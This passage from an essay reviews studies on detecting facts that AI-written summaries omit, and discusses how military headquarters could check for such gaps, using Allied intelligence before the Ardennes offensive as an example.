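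Fox and colleagues tested a second remedy, in which a model lists the facts in a transcript and then checks whether each one appears in the note that summarises it. One version detected only 36.9 per cent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete ones. This was much better than the standard checks, but the researchers chose the threshold for a warning after seeing results.

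Lin and colleagues trained a smaller model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would include in a summary. Their system looks for the most important sentences missing from an AI-written summary. For 25 patients, at least one of two doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a general language model judged importance. Each check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

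A military version of this system would learn what earlier officers had thought important. If engineers had trained it on Allied summaries from the autumn of 1944, it might have given a low rank to reports from the quiet Ardennes front. Checks against the original documents also cannot reveal information that nobody collected, so they would have missed most of the gap in Kumar's disaster reports.

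Officers could also make some estimates without the model, as the Third Army's order of battle team did without Ultra. They would have to write down each estimate before seeing the model's answer. Comparing the two would show what each had missed, though any gap in the original reports would affect both. Every participant in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment answered before receiving advice, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped.

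Finally, a headquarters could regularly test itself by taking old reports, removing one decisive item or hiding it among ordinary ones, and seeing whether the model and the staff notice. Researchers have used this method to measure models, and Skitka used unannounced events for the same purpose with students. The tests would give the headquarters an estimate of how often it misses something. Allied commanders had no such estimate for Ultra. It would probably be too optimistic, because the staff can test only for omissions it has thought of, while an enemy will look for others.
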